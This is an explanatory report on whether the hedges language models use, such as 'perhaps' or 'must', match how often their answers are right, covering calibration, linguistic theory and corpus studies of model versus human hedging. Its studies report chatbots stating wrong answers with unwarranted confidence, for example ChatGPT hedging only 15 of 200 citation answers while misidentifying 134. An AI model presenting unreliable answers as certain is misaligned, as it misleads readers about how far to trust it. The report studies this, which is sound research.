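# Do the Hedges Language Models Use Track Their Actual Reliability?

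## What it means for a hedge to track reliability

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "perhaps", "I think" or "it appears that". People use hedges to show how far to trust a remark. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce the same words, and readers tend to interpret them the same way. Researchers can test whether readers are right to do so by comparing the wording of a model's answers with how often those answers are correct.

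In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a test that shows the problem on a small scale. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) announced the results on 5 March in *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gives them in full. The researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from 20 news publishers and pasted it into eight AI search tools, making 1,600 queries in all. They asked each tool to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They kept the task easy by choosing excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

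The tools together got more than 60% of the queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but it signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, opens with these striking figures. However, the published totals do not show how many of ChatGPT's 15 doubtful responses were wrong. They could all have been wrong, which would still leave 119 wrong answers with no warning, or all right, in which case a hedge from ChatGPT was a sign of a correct answer. The figures also come from a single run of each query, on products that their makers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

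Researchers were studying this question before ChatGPT. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked BlenderBot, a chit-chat system from Facebook, trivia questions and had people label each answer for correctness and for how confident it sounded. Under 5% of its answers were correct and nearly 30% sounded confident. Only 14% of the confident answers were right. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) then showed that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, could learn to attach a reasonably accurate confidence level to its answers to arithmetic problems. By 2025, Ulmer and colleagues had counted 53 relevant publications.

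### Hedges, boosters and plain statements

The opposite of a hedge is a booster, a word or phrase that strengthens the commitment, such as "definitely" or "I'm certain". A claim with neither is a plain statement. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, call hedges "weakeners" and boosters "strengtheners", and use "epistemic marker" for both. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, define an epistemic marker more narrowly, as an expression of doubt or caution. In this report, the term covers both hedges and boosters.

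Some hedges are epistemic modals or evidentials. An epistemic modal expresses what is possible or necessary given what someone knows, like "might" in "she might be home". An evidential indicates whether the speaker saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English uses words like "reportedly" for this, and some other languages use word endings. The word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes the modals "might", "could" and "may" and the evidential verbs "seem" and "appear".

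### Where an answer comes from

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text so far. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing until its predictions are good. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a model at this stage, Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

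Developers next put the model through instruction tuning, in which it learns from examples of requests with suitable responses. In preference training, which follows, people or models standing in for them compare responses and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and its scores guide further training of the original model. Tülu 3 405B, which has been trained this way, completed the same prompt with two tidy sentences about Bush and his dates in office. Many developers now add a round of training on problems with checkable answers. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and hedging is partly style too, so there is reason to expect preference training to affect hedging.

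In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text, produces errors even when the text contains none. Birthdays are the clearest example, because nothing else about a person helps to predict the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining.

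A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers from commercial services can vary even at temperature zero, where the software should always choose the most likely token.

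Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Researchers usually call an estimate of how sure a model is its intrinsic confidence, and they mostly base it on how consistently the model answers the same question. A model that gives the same answer twenty times is in one sense sure of it, while one that gives a dozen different answers is not. Researchers can make this estimate without assuming anything about what, if anything, goes on in the model besides calculation.

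### From the chance of being right to the reader's belief

A hedge works only if four things match: the chance that the answer is right, the model's intrinsic confidence in it, the words around the answer, and what the reader believes after reading them. A mismatch can occur between any one of these and the next.

A model's confidence can differ from its chance of being right. For example, a model may give the same wrong answer twenty times out of twenty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such errors "honest mistakes". Honest wording cannot help with them, because the model has no doubt to express; it needs better knowledge. These errors are not rare. The paper reviews published results on factual questions and finds that, given one right and one wrong answer, measures of confidence typically rank the right one higher 70 to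 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the birthday example, the model's words don't match its confidence, because it gives three conflicting dates without hedging any of them. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, found this mismatch in every model they tried from the Gemini and GPT families of the time. With an ordinary question prompt, the models never hedged, even on questions where their repeated answers contradicted one another.

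A model might hedge consistently but not as people do, so that its "perhaps" marks a definite level of confidence that differs from what a person would guess. Liu and Cohan tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 versions. Most models kept the hedges in roughly the same order of confidence from task to task, though much of that stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. The confidence levels behind individual hedges were close together and shifted with the task.

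So the information often exists and fails to reach the wording. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states when someone asks. Mielke and colleagues had seen something similar in BlenderBot, where a small add-on program could predict fairly well which answers were correct. (It did almost as well from the question alone, which suggests that much of what it had picked up was simply which questions are hard.)

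Hedges also affect whether readers rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on boosters. Readers thus treat an answer without a hedge as confident, whether or not anything in the model warrants that confidence. Hedging can also make readers too doubtful. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a confident model whose cautious wording leads users to doubt accurate information. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that readers' confidence generally matched the accuracy of the answers less well than the model's own confidence did. The gap narrowed when the researchers chose wording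 that matched the model's confidence.

A model's hedges could match its accuracy without reflecting its confidence in any particular answer. Yona, Geva and Matias worry about a model that learns to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. Obscure questions are harder, so its hedges would fall on wrong answers more often than on right ones. Lin and colleagues make a related point, that a model could get its confidence levels right just by imitating a person who does. A reader may not care as long as the hedges match accuracy, but they would stop matching it on, say, an obscure subject that the model knows well.

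### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 without a hedge and 20 with one.

| Wording | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56 | 24 | 70% |
| Hedged | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All answers | 64 | 36 | 64% |

Hedged answers are right 40% of the time and plain ones 70%, so the hedges carry information about reliability. Discrimination is the term for how well expressed confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The hedges are less useful for spotting errors, because only 12 of the 36 wrong answers carry one. The other 24 look just like the correct plain answers.

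Calibration, a separate property, is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and the share of its answers that are correct at that level of confidence. Lin and colleagues explain that if a calibrated model gives 90% confidence to a set of answers, 90% of them are correct. The table cannot show whether the invented model is calibrated, because "I think" has no number attached. If readers take a plain statement to mean 95% confidence and a hedge to mean 60%, the model is overconfident by 25 points in its plain answers and 20 points in its hedged ones. If readers instead take them to mean 70% and 40%, the model is perfectly calibrated with the same answers.

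Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias give the example of a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Similarly, if the invented model opened all 100 answers with "I'm about 64% sure", the hedge would be accurate but would not help a reader decide which answers to check. A model can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If it put 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one, it would separate them perfectly but be wildly overconfident about the wrong ones.

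Faithful calibration is agreement between a model's intrinsic confidence and its decisiveness, which is how certain a sentence sounds to a reader on a scale from 0 to 1. It does not depend on whether the answer is true. The table can't be used to measure it because it records no repeated runs. If the model would give the same 24 wrong plain answers on every run, its plain wording was faithful despite the errors. If it would answer differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday, the wording was at fault and better hedging could have flagged the errors. This distinction matters more to a developer deciding what to fix than to a reader who has received a wrong answer.

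How useful hedges are to a reader depends on reliance, the decision to act on an answer instead of checking it or ignoring it. A reader who looks up every hedged answer and accepts the rest makes 20 checks and catches 12 errors. Checking 20 answers at random would catch about seven, so the hedges save some work. Eight of the 20 checks are unnecessary, which is little wasted effort. But the reader still accepts 24 wrong answers out of 80, an error rate that may be acceptable for a pub quiz but is plainly too high for drug doses.

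## Deciding which words express uncertainty

The invented model hedged 20 of its 100 answers, but that number depends on which words a researcher counts as hedges. "I think it's Lisbon" is easy to classify. "It's about 50 kilometres", "it must be Lisbon" and "you may want to check" are harder, and two researchers who classify them differently can get different results from the same answers. Linguists have argued about such cases for half a century, and several of their distinctions change how an answer should be scored.

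### Blurring a claim or backing away from it

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" in 1972 for words that make a category fuzzier or less fuzzy. A robin is a bird without qualification, so "a robin is sort of a bird" sounds false, while "a penguin is sort of a bird" sounds about right. "Sort of" doesn't express doubt here, since a zoologist who knew everything about penguins could say it.

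Ten years later, Prince, Frader and Bosk studied how doctors talk to one another and split hedges into approximators and shields. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) explains that approximators make the content of a claim less exact, while shields change the speaker's relationship to it. Someone who says "his feet were sort of blue" may be entirely sure that they were bluish, while someone who says "I think his feet were blue" means plain blue but isn't sure. Shields are either plausibility shields, such as "I think", or attribution shields, such as "according to her estimates", which make another person responsible for the claim.

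An approximator, such as "about", changes what counts as a correct answer. "The Channel Tunnel is about 50 kilometres long" is true, although the exact length is a little more. A shield, such as "I think", leaves the claim unchanged. "I think the Channel Tunnel is 60 kilometres long" is wrong, even though the hedge gives the reader some warning. A researcher who treats the two alike would count the first answer as expressing doubt when it may not. The wording can't always show whether the speaker is unsure, because people also say "about" when they have forgotten the exact figure.

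Shields are more closely linked to reliability than approximators are, at least in people. Paige and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answering trivia questions expressed more doubt when they felt less sure of knowing the answer, and a later multiple-choice test showed that the feeling was accurate. Approximators often express something other than doubt. In a matching game, a player described a picture to a partner as "a car, sort of silvery purple colored", and by the fifth round as just "the purple car". The player could see the car equally well both times, and dropped the hedge because the two of them had settled on a name for it.

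People also hedge to be polite. Ken Hyland, a linguist who studies academic writing, treats hedges and boosters as paired tools for managing readers. As Yang and Guo (2025) summarise his account in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, writers hedge to mark a claim as provisional and to show respect for colleagues' views, and use boosters to express conviction and shut out alternatives. A polite hedge may therefore come from someone who has no doubt. Paige and colleagues cite a study of pupils tutoring one another, in which confident tutors hedged to spare their partners' feelings, and the partners solved more problems when the tutors hedged.

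Some hedges don't express uncertainty, as when a chatbot that has found a definite mistake writes "you might want to look at line two again." *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counts this "performed" hesitancy separately from genuine hesitancy, and reports about twice as much performed hesitancy per word in model text as in human text. Counting the two together would make models look more uncertain than they are.

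### What "might", "probably" and "must" commit a speaker to

The standard account of modal words comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who analyses them as quantifying over possible worlds (Bijl de Vroe, Guillou and colleagues, 2021, *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction*). A possible world is a complete way things could be. Epistemic modals concern the worlds compatible with what the speaker knows. "It might be Lisbon" is true if the answer is Lisbon in at least one of those worlds, and "it must be Lisbon" is true if the answer is Lisbon in all of them. Permission works the same way but concerns the worlds in which everyone keeps to the rules, which is why "may" can mean both "perhaps" and "is allowed to".

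"Probably" falls between "in some worlds" and "in all worlds". Kratzer handled it by ranking the worlds by how normal they are. Seth Yalcin and Daniel Lassiter instead use probability directly, so that "it's probably Lisbon" is true when the probability of Lisbon is above a threshold. Yalcin sets the threshold at one half, while Lassiter lets it vary with context.

Ranking possibilities without assigning them probabilities can give the wrong answer. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, every ticket is equally likely to win. Kratzer's original definition then implies that ticket 1 is as likely to win as the other 99 put together. Probabilities avoid this error because they can be added, which gives 1% for ticket 1 and 99% for the rest.

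Suppose a model writes that a chapel was "probably built in 1519, and probably by a Flemish mason", and each claim has an independent 60% chance of being right. Both hedges are apt on the threshold view, but the chance that the whole sentence is right is only 36%. Someone who marks long answers with one verdict per sentence would therefore mark sentences like this wrong most of the time.

"Must" has caused the longest argument. In 1972, Lauri Karttunen pointed out that "John must have left" seems weaker than "John has left". Yet if "must" means true in every world compatible with what the speaker knows, it should make a claim as strong as possible. Someone who watched John go would say that he had left, whereas "must have" suggests that the speaker is guessing from evidence such as his missing coat. Kratzer's ranking can explain the weakness, because it lets "must" cover only the most normal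 worlds, and the actual world may not be one of them.

In *Must … stay … strong!* (2010), Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies replied that Karttunen's observation confuses weakness with indirectness. In their view, "must" commits the speaker fully to a claim and adds that the speaker inferred it instead of observing it. Someone who sees wet umbrellas coming through the door would say "it must be raining", but someone standing in the rain wouldn't. The inference can be certain, as when a ball is in one of three boxes, two are empty, and the speaker concludes "it must be in the third". They also point out that "it must be raining, but perhaps it isn't" sounds like a contradiction.

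Lassiter answered with sentences from ordinary writing in which someone says that something "must" be so and then admits to not knowing for sure. So "must" does not always weaken a claim, as the box example shows, but it does not always express certainty either. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) use a scheme from the linguist Kasper Boye that separates the speaker's evidence, which can be direct or indirect, from the speaker's commitment to the claim, which can be full, partial or neutral. In these terms, both camps agree that "must" signals indirect evidence but disagree about how much commitment it expresses.

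The measured gap between plain and hedged answers depends on whether "it must be Lisbon" counts as hedged. Suppose that ten of the invented model's 80 plain answers contained "must be", and that nine of the ten were right. On von Fintel and Gillies's view, the ten stay among the plain answers, which are right 70% of the time, against 40% for the hedged ones. On Karttunen's view, they move to the hedged group, so plain answers are right 67% of the time and hedged ones 57%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to about 10, although the model hasn't changed. It seems safest to record "must" separately and give the result both ways.

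Existing tools tend to classify words such as "must" and "have to" without discussing whether they express uncertainty. The word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* omits "must", so "it must be Lisbon" counts as a plain statement. The program that Bijl de Vroe and colleagues built treats "have to" as a sign of uncertainty.

All of these accounts refer to what the speaker knows, which makes them hard to apply to a chatbot. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, argue that a person who says "John must be at home" is showing a listener the state of her own judgement, and that ChatGPT can only mimic this because it has no judgement to show. Even if they are right, the mimicry might still be useful to a reader. The share of correct answers or the model's intrinsic confidence can stand in for what a human speaker knows when testing whether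 it is.

### What a word list gets wrong

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* describes its word list in full, which makes it a good one to try out. Besides modals such as "may", the hedges include "perhaps", "possibly" and "probably", and the boosters include "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly". A match does not count if a negative word such as "not" or "never" occurs in the three words before it. The score is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, per 100 words. Here is an invented answer of 40 words about a chapel:

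> Visitors may take photographs in the chapel. The east window may be a replacement. Perhaps start with the crypt. This is not definitely the oldest chapel in the county. The work finished in 1519, possibly under a Flemish mason.

| Wording | Function | Label from the list |
|---|---|---|
| "may take photographs" | Permission | Hedge |
| "may be a replacement" | Doubt | Hedge |
| "Perhaps start" | Politeness | Hedge |
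| "not definitely the oldest" | Doubt | None |
| "possibly under a Flemish mason" | Doubt about the mason only | Hedge |

The list produces four hits, of which two express doubt, so its precision (the share of hits that are right) is 50%. It finds two of the three expressions of doubt, so its recall (the share of real cases found) is 67%. The overall score is less bad, at −10 against −7.5 for a correct count, because false hits and misses partly cancel out. A list can therefore give a tolerable average for a large body of text while mislabelling many individual answers, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check whether the hedged answers are the wrong ones.

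Negation causes trouble because its position changes the meaning. "Definitely not the oldest" expresses confidence, while "not definitely the oldest" expresses doubt. The three-word rule correctly counts only the first as a booster, but it fails to count the second as a hedge. Li and colleagues gave the similar pair "I am certain that not P" and "I am not certain that P", and left negation out of their experiments to keep them simple.

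A hedge's scope is how much of the sentence it covers. In the last sentence of the answer, "possibly" applies to the mason but not to the date. If the work actually finished in 1591, a researcher who labels whole sentences would wrongly record that the model had hedged the date. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) gives a medical example: "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis." The thickening is certain and only the diagnosis is in doubt. No single word in "raises the question of" is a hedge, so a list of single words would miss it.

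What counts as an error also depends on the purpose. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues want to know which events in the news happened. For them, "uncertain" is the right label for "Visitors may take photographs", because the sentence doesn't show whether anyone did. The same label would be an error for someone asking whether a chatbot that wrote the sentence was sure of the rule.

### Lists, annotators and language models

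Word lists take little effort to use, and anyone can repeat the count. Researchers can also improve a list by checking it against their own texts. The *Fragility* study considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but found no hedges among 200 examples. In "your reaction is reasonable", the word expresses a judgment rather than uncertainty. The list therefore excludes those words, and it also leaves out "would" and "should". However, it lacks "I think" and only partly catches phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but".

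Yang and Guo searched 1.3 million words of research articles for more than 200 items and read every match in context to exclude false hits. For example, they counted "could" in "the research outcomes could also be a result of" the time spent, but not where it was used to say that a method was unable to do something. The two agreed on 95% of their decisions. This checking raises precision but doesn't improve recall, because the readers never see the hedges that the search missed.

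Software can do some of the checking by analysing grammar. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues combined a list of 530 phrases with a parser, a program that identifies how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Their system applies a modal word to an event only if a grammatical path links the two, so in "Johnson doubts that Labour will win the election", it links "doubts" to "win". They tested the system on 100 events from news articles, and precision and recall were both 0.81. Ten of the 17 errors they analysed came from the parsing.

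Human annotation is slower, but it produces examples that other methods can learn from. For *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), two linguists marked the hedges and their scope in more than 20,000 sentences of medical and biological writing, and a chief linguist settled disagreements. *Negated bio-events* reports that 11,871 of the sentences come from abstracts, 6,383 from clinical reports and 2,670 from full articles. The annotators marked the shortest phrase that expressed the uncertainty as the hedge, and the longest stretch of text it could cover as its scope. The text that remains after deleting the marked stretches should be factual.

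The biological part of BioScope became training data for the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition in which 23 teams built programs to find hedges. The best program for biology papers found 88% of the uncertain sentences, and 85% of the sentences it flagged were uncertain. On Wikipedia articles, the best program found only 52% of the uncertain sentences, and 72% of those it flagged were uncertain. Another task was to mark exactly which words each hedge covered. The best program found 55% of the correct spans, and 60% of the spans it marked were correct. A span with a bracket on the wrong side of a comma got no credit.

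Farkas and colleagues suggest that hedging in biology papers follows fairly simple patterns, whereas the Wikipedia examples are more varied. The Wikipedia annotators were also looking for something broader, which the site's editors call weasel words. These include vague sources such as "some people claim", superlatives such as "best", and the words "clearly" and "obviously", which the *Fragility* list classes as boosters. A detector trained on the Wikipedia data would therefore label some of a model's most confident sentences as uncertain.

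The newest option is to ask a language model to pick out the hedges. Paige and colleagues tried this on 5,508 lines of transcripts of people retelling a Road Runner cartoon from memory. About a quarter of the lines contained a hedge. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an instruction and three worked examples, and compared it with BERT, a much smaller and older model that they trained on four fifths of the annotated lines. BERT did far better. GPT-4o found most of the hedges but also flagged many words that the annotators had not.

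| Method | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list with parser (Bijl de Vroe and colleagues) | 100 news events | 81% | 81% |
| Best 2010 program (Farkas and colleagues) | Biology sentences | 85% | 88% |
| Best 2010 program (Farkas and colleagues) | Wikipedia sentences | 72% | 52% |
| BERT, trained on annotations (Paige and colleagues) | Spoken stories | 88% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, three examples (Paige and colleagues) | Spoken stories | 61% | 85% |
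| GPT-4o, instruction and one example (Paige and colleagues) | Spoken stories | 43% | 71% |

The rows are not directly comparable because they cover different texts and count different things: events, sentences or single words. Paige and colleagues conclude that even enormous language models cannot reliably recognise hedges, but GPT-4o's errors suggest a narrower problem. Of the 100 mistakes they sorted, 66 were false positives, and 37 of those were hesitations such as "uh". The annotators had decided in advance not to count hesitations, although they accept that these can work as hedges. BERT had thousands of examples from which to learn that rule, while GPT-4o had three. Fuller instructions might have prevented many of the errors, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4o.

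Human labels also contain errors. Paige and colleagues examined 100 disagreements between BERT and the annotations and attributed 34 to annotator mistakes, mostly involving "like", "just" and vague endings such as "and stuff". Yet two people had agreed almost perfectly on a sample of the transcripts, scoring 0.985 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some cases are ambiguous in a transcript. In "he just hits the ground", "just" could mean that he did nothing else, or it could soften the claim.

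None of the texts in the table is a chatbot's answer. Paige and colleagues report that the forms and frequency of hedges vary from one kind of text to another, so a tool's good score on biology papers is weak evidence that it will work well on chatbot answers. Researchers using any of these tools on model answers should first label a few hundred of those answers by hand and compare the tool's output with their labels.

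### Whether models choose the right word

The difficulties discussed so far have been the reader's, but a model might also use the words wrongly, writing "must" where the evidence supports only "may". Li and colleagues argue that studies of model confidence usually assume that models can use these words correctly. They test this assumption with short stories that contain all the necessary evidence.

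In a typical story, someone hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. One version rules out two boxes, so the toy must be in the third, while the other rules out only one, so the toy may be in either of the remaining two. The researchers gave 150 such stories to eight openly available models from 2024, four with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and four with 70 or 72 billion. The models had to choose between "may" or "might" and "must" or "have to".

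The small models got between 51% and 72% right and the large ones between 80% and 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right. Qwen2-7B, one of the small models, got both right for 2.4% of the pairs but was right 51% of the time overall, so it must have chosen the same kind of word for both versions nearly every time, whatever the evidence. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, got both right for 91% of the pairs.

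All four model families did better when the right answer was "must", so their typical mistake was to claim certainty when the story left two possibilities open. An overconfident answer could therefore come from a poor choice of word rather than from the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right.

A second experiment used stories in which one character moves an object while another is away. The models had to pick whichever of "know", "believe" and "doubt" fitted statements about where the object was and where each character thought it was. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 73%, and the models did much better on facts than on beliefs. Each story came with eight statements, and six of the eight models never got all eight right.

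These results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues did not give the stories to people. For the box stories, they cite an earlier study in which adults scored 97 to 100% on a similar task. They cite no human scores for the verbs, and people too may find the line between "know" and "believe" unclear. Both experiments also asked models to choose from a short list of options, which is not quite the same as writing an answer freely. The box test may already be too easy for current models, since Qwen's large model improved from 82% to 95% between one version and the next.

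Li and colleagues looked only at the words the models chose. Dasgupta, Patel and colleagues looked inside several models and found patterns of activity that distinguish sentences describing possible, impossible and nonsensical things. This suggests that a model can represent a difference in possibility even if it chooses the wrong word for it, though the distinction they found is not the one between "may" and "must".

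## Counting hedges in model writing and human writing

A model that uses "may" and "must" correctly might still hedge much less often than a person writing about the same subject. Linguists measure this difference by counting words in a corpus, a large collection of texts. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. The students' essays contained 1,659 hedges, compared with 543 in ChatGPT's.

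### From raw counts to a comparison

Linguists divide the number of hedges by the number of words to compare corpora of different lengths. The students used 21.25 hedges per 1,000 words across 78,060 words, and ChatGPT used 7.46 per 1,000 across 72,819.

A difference in rates can arise by chance, especially in a small corpus. The log-likelihood test checks for this and needs only four numbers, as Lancaster University explains in its teaching material: the number of hits and the total number of words in each corpus. The first step is to work out how many hedges each corpus would contain if the rate were the same in both. Together they have 2,202 hedges in 150,879 words, so ChatGPT's essays would contain about 1,063 and the students' about 1,139. The formula, which appears in *common statistics used in corpus linguistics*, compares the real counts with these expected ones, using natural logarithms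 (ln):

LL = 2 × [543 × ln(543 ÷ 1,063) + 1,659 × ln(1,659 ÷ 1,139)] ≈ 518

The score would be zero if the real counts equalled the expected ones, because both logarithms would be zero. A score of 518 is far above 3.8, the threshold Jiang and Hyland use for significance, which chance would exceed less than 5% of the time.

CASS's *Log Ratio*, a guide from a research centre at Lancaster, points out that the log-likelihood score shows how much evidence there is for a difference, even though the difference may be small. With ten times as much text and the same rates, the score would be ten times as high. Jiang and Hyland therefore also give the percentage difference, which is the gap between the two rates divided by one of them. ChatGPT's rate is 65% below the students' rate, but if the gap is divided by ChatGPT's rate instead, the difference is 185%. Both figures describe the same gap, so it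 is worth checking which rate a study divided by.

The test also treats each word as independent of the others, but a student who likes "perhaps" may use it six times in one essay. *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests* recommends a resampling test instead. One way is to shuffle whole essays between the two groups many times and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears. The gap between ChatGPT and the students is so wide that it would probably still be statistically significant under such a test.

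These counts are useful only if the matched words are actually hedges. Jiang and Hyland searched for 140 items from a list by Hyland and read each match in context, excluding cases such as "may" used for permission. Both independently coded a tenth of the material and agreed on 96% of it.

### What the essays show

ChatGPT also used fewer boosters than the students, 3.05 per 1,000 words against 9.88. Hedges outnumbered boosters by about 2.4 to one in its essays and 2.2 to one in theirs. So ChatGPT made more plain statements rather than replacing hedges with boosters, and readers tend to take plain statements as confident.

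The size of the hedging gap depends heavily on which words count as hedges. "Would" accounts for 599 of the students' hedges and only 18 of ChatGPT's. In an essay on whether to ban boxing, "would" may describe the effects of a ban without expressing doubt. ChatGPT's most frequent hedge was "often", which limits how widely a claim applies and need not express doubt either. Readers can use the published word counts to try stricter lists.

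| Words counted | ChatGPT, per 1,000 words | Students, per 1,000 words | ChatGPT relative to students |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 | −65% |
| All hedges except "would" | 7.21 | 13.58 | −47% |
| "Could", "may", "might", "possible", "possibly", "likely", "unlikely", "probably", "perhaps" | 3.67 | 7.96 | −54% |

ChatGPT still hedged about half as often as the students on both stricter counts. Hyland's list also classes "think" and "believe" as boosters, and the students used them 142 times. Counting them as hedges, as this report would count "I think", widens the gap a little.

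It is harder to draw conclusions from the gap about language models in general. The essays came from the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, which is several generations old. The prompt cast it as "an expert in academic writing" and asked for 16 essays at a time in "a persuasive writing style", which may well have discouraged hedging. The students were also an unusual comparison group. They used far more hedges, boosters and other markers of the writer's attitude than published research articles do, and Jiang and Hyland suggest that inexperience may have led them to overuse these markers. But ChatGPT used fewer of them than the research articles too, so the students' unusual writing cannot fully explain the gap.

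### Other prompts and newer models

Comparisons of model and human writing depend heavily on the prompt. Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, reported that ChatGPT used fewer hedges and boosters than students. Crosthwaite, in *Corpora, Prompts, and Pedagogy*, describes a partial replication, submitted for publication in 2026, that used GPT-4 and the same student essays. With Jiang and Hyland's prompt, the model again used fewer of the words and phrases that guide and address readers, a broad group that includes hedges, but the difference in boosters was not significant. When the researchers told GPT-4 to use more hedges, among other things, it produced more of these markers overall than the students had. It also used more boosters than before, although the new prompt had not asked for more.

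Crosthwaite concludes that hedge counts describe the output of a particular prompt rather than a fixed trait of the model. The counts are also a poor measure of doubt, because an instruction to hedge more adds hedges without making any claim less likely to be true.

In an earlier study (2025), Mo and Crosthwaite compared 30 human texts from a corpus of British university writing with 90 from ChatGPT, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot. The people used significantly more hedges and boosters, but the effect for hedges was small. Whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text accounted for about 5% of the variation in how the texts ranked by hedge use. Meta AI's texts had especially few hedges. The results also varied by subject. In classics, the chatbots used slightly more hedges, boosters and similar markers than the people did, though each subject had only five human texts.

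The clearest case of models hedging more than people comes from *Saying More Than They Know*, which compared 75 texts by newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) with 75 by human experts and 75 by non-experts, all on similar topics. The models used performed hesitancy, wording that sounds uncertain without tying the doubt to any evidence, at twice the human rate. This does not show that they expressed more real doubt than the people did. The prompt may again have contributed, because it told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Other models have since overtaken all four, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of December 2026.

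People used hedging words about 40% more often than models in a persuasion experiment reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers offered people bonuses for talking quiz takers into a particular answer, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 the same task. They counted Hyland's hedges automatically, without checking the context.

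Liu and colleagues told the persuaders which answer to argue for, and about half the time it was the wrong one, so a hedge in these chats may be a tactic rather than a sign of the persuader's own doubt. Message length also complicates the comparison. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the people about 14. On those averages, a quiz taker talking to Claude would see more than three times as many hedges as one talking to a person, even though Claude hedged less per word.

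### Hedges in text that people and models share

Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, looked for signs of people writing with language models in 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", in the abstracts. The rate fell by 22.8% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25. Hedging also fell at each of the two conferences with papers from both periods, by 31% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR.

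A reader would notice a smaller change than the percentage suggests. Abstracts average 177 words, so if none had more than one hedge, about one in three contained a hedge before ChatGPT and about one in four afterwards.

Jang and colleagues think that language models are removing hedges. They argue that if researchers had become bolder, assertive words should have become more common as well. This is plausible, but they did not identify which abstracts a model had helped to write. They cite an estimate that models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the whole period after ChatGPT's release, those abstracts would have had to lose all their hedges to produce a fall of this size. Either machine-learning researchers used models much more than the estimate suggests, which is possible, or something else also reduced hedging.

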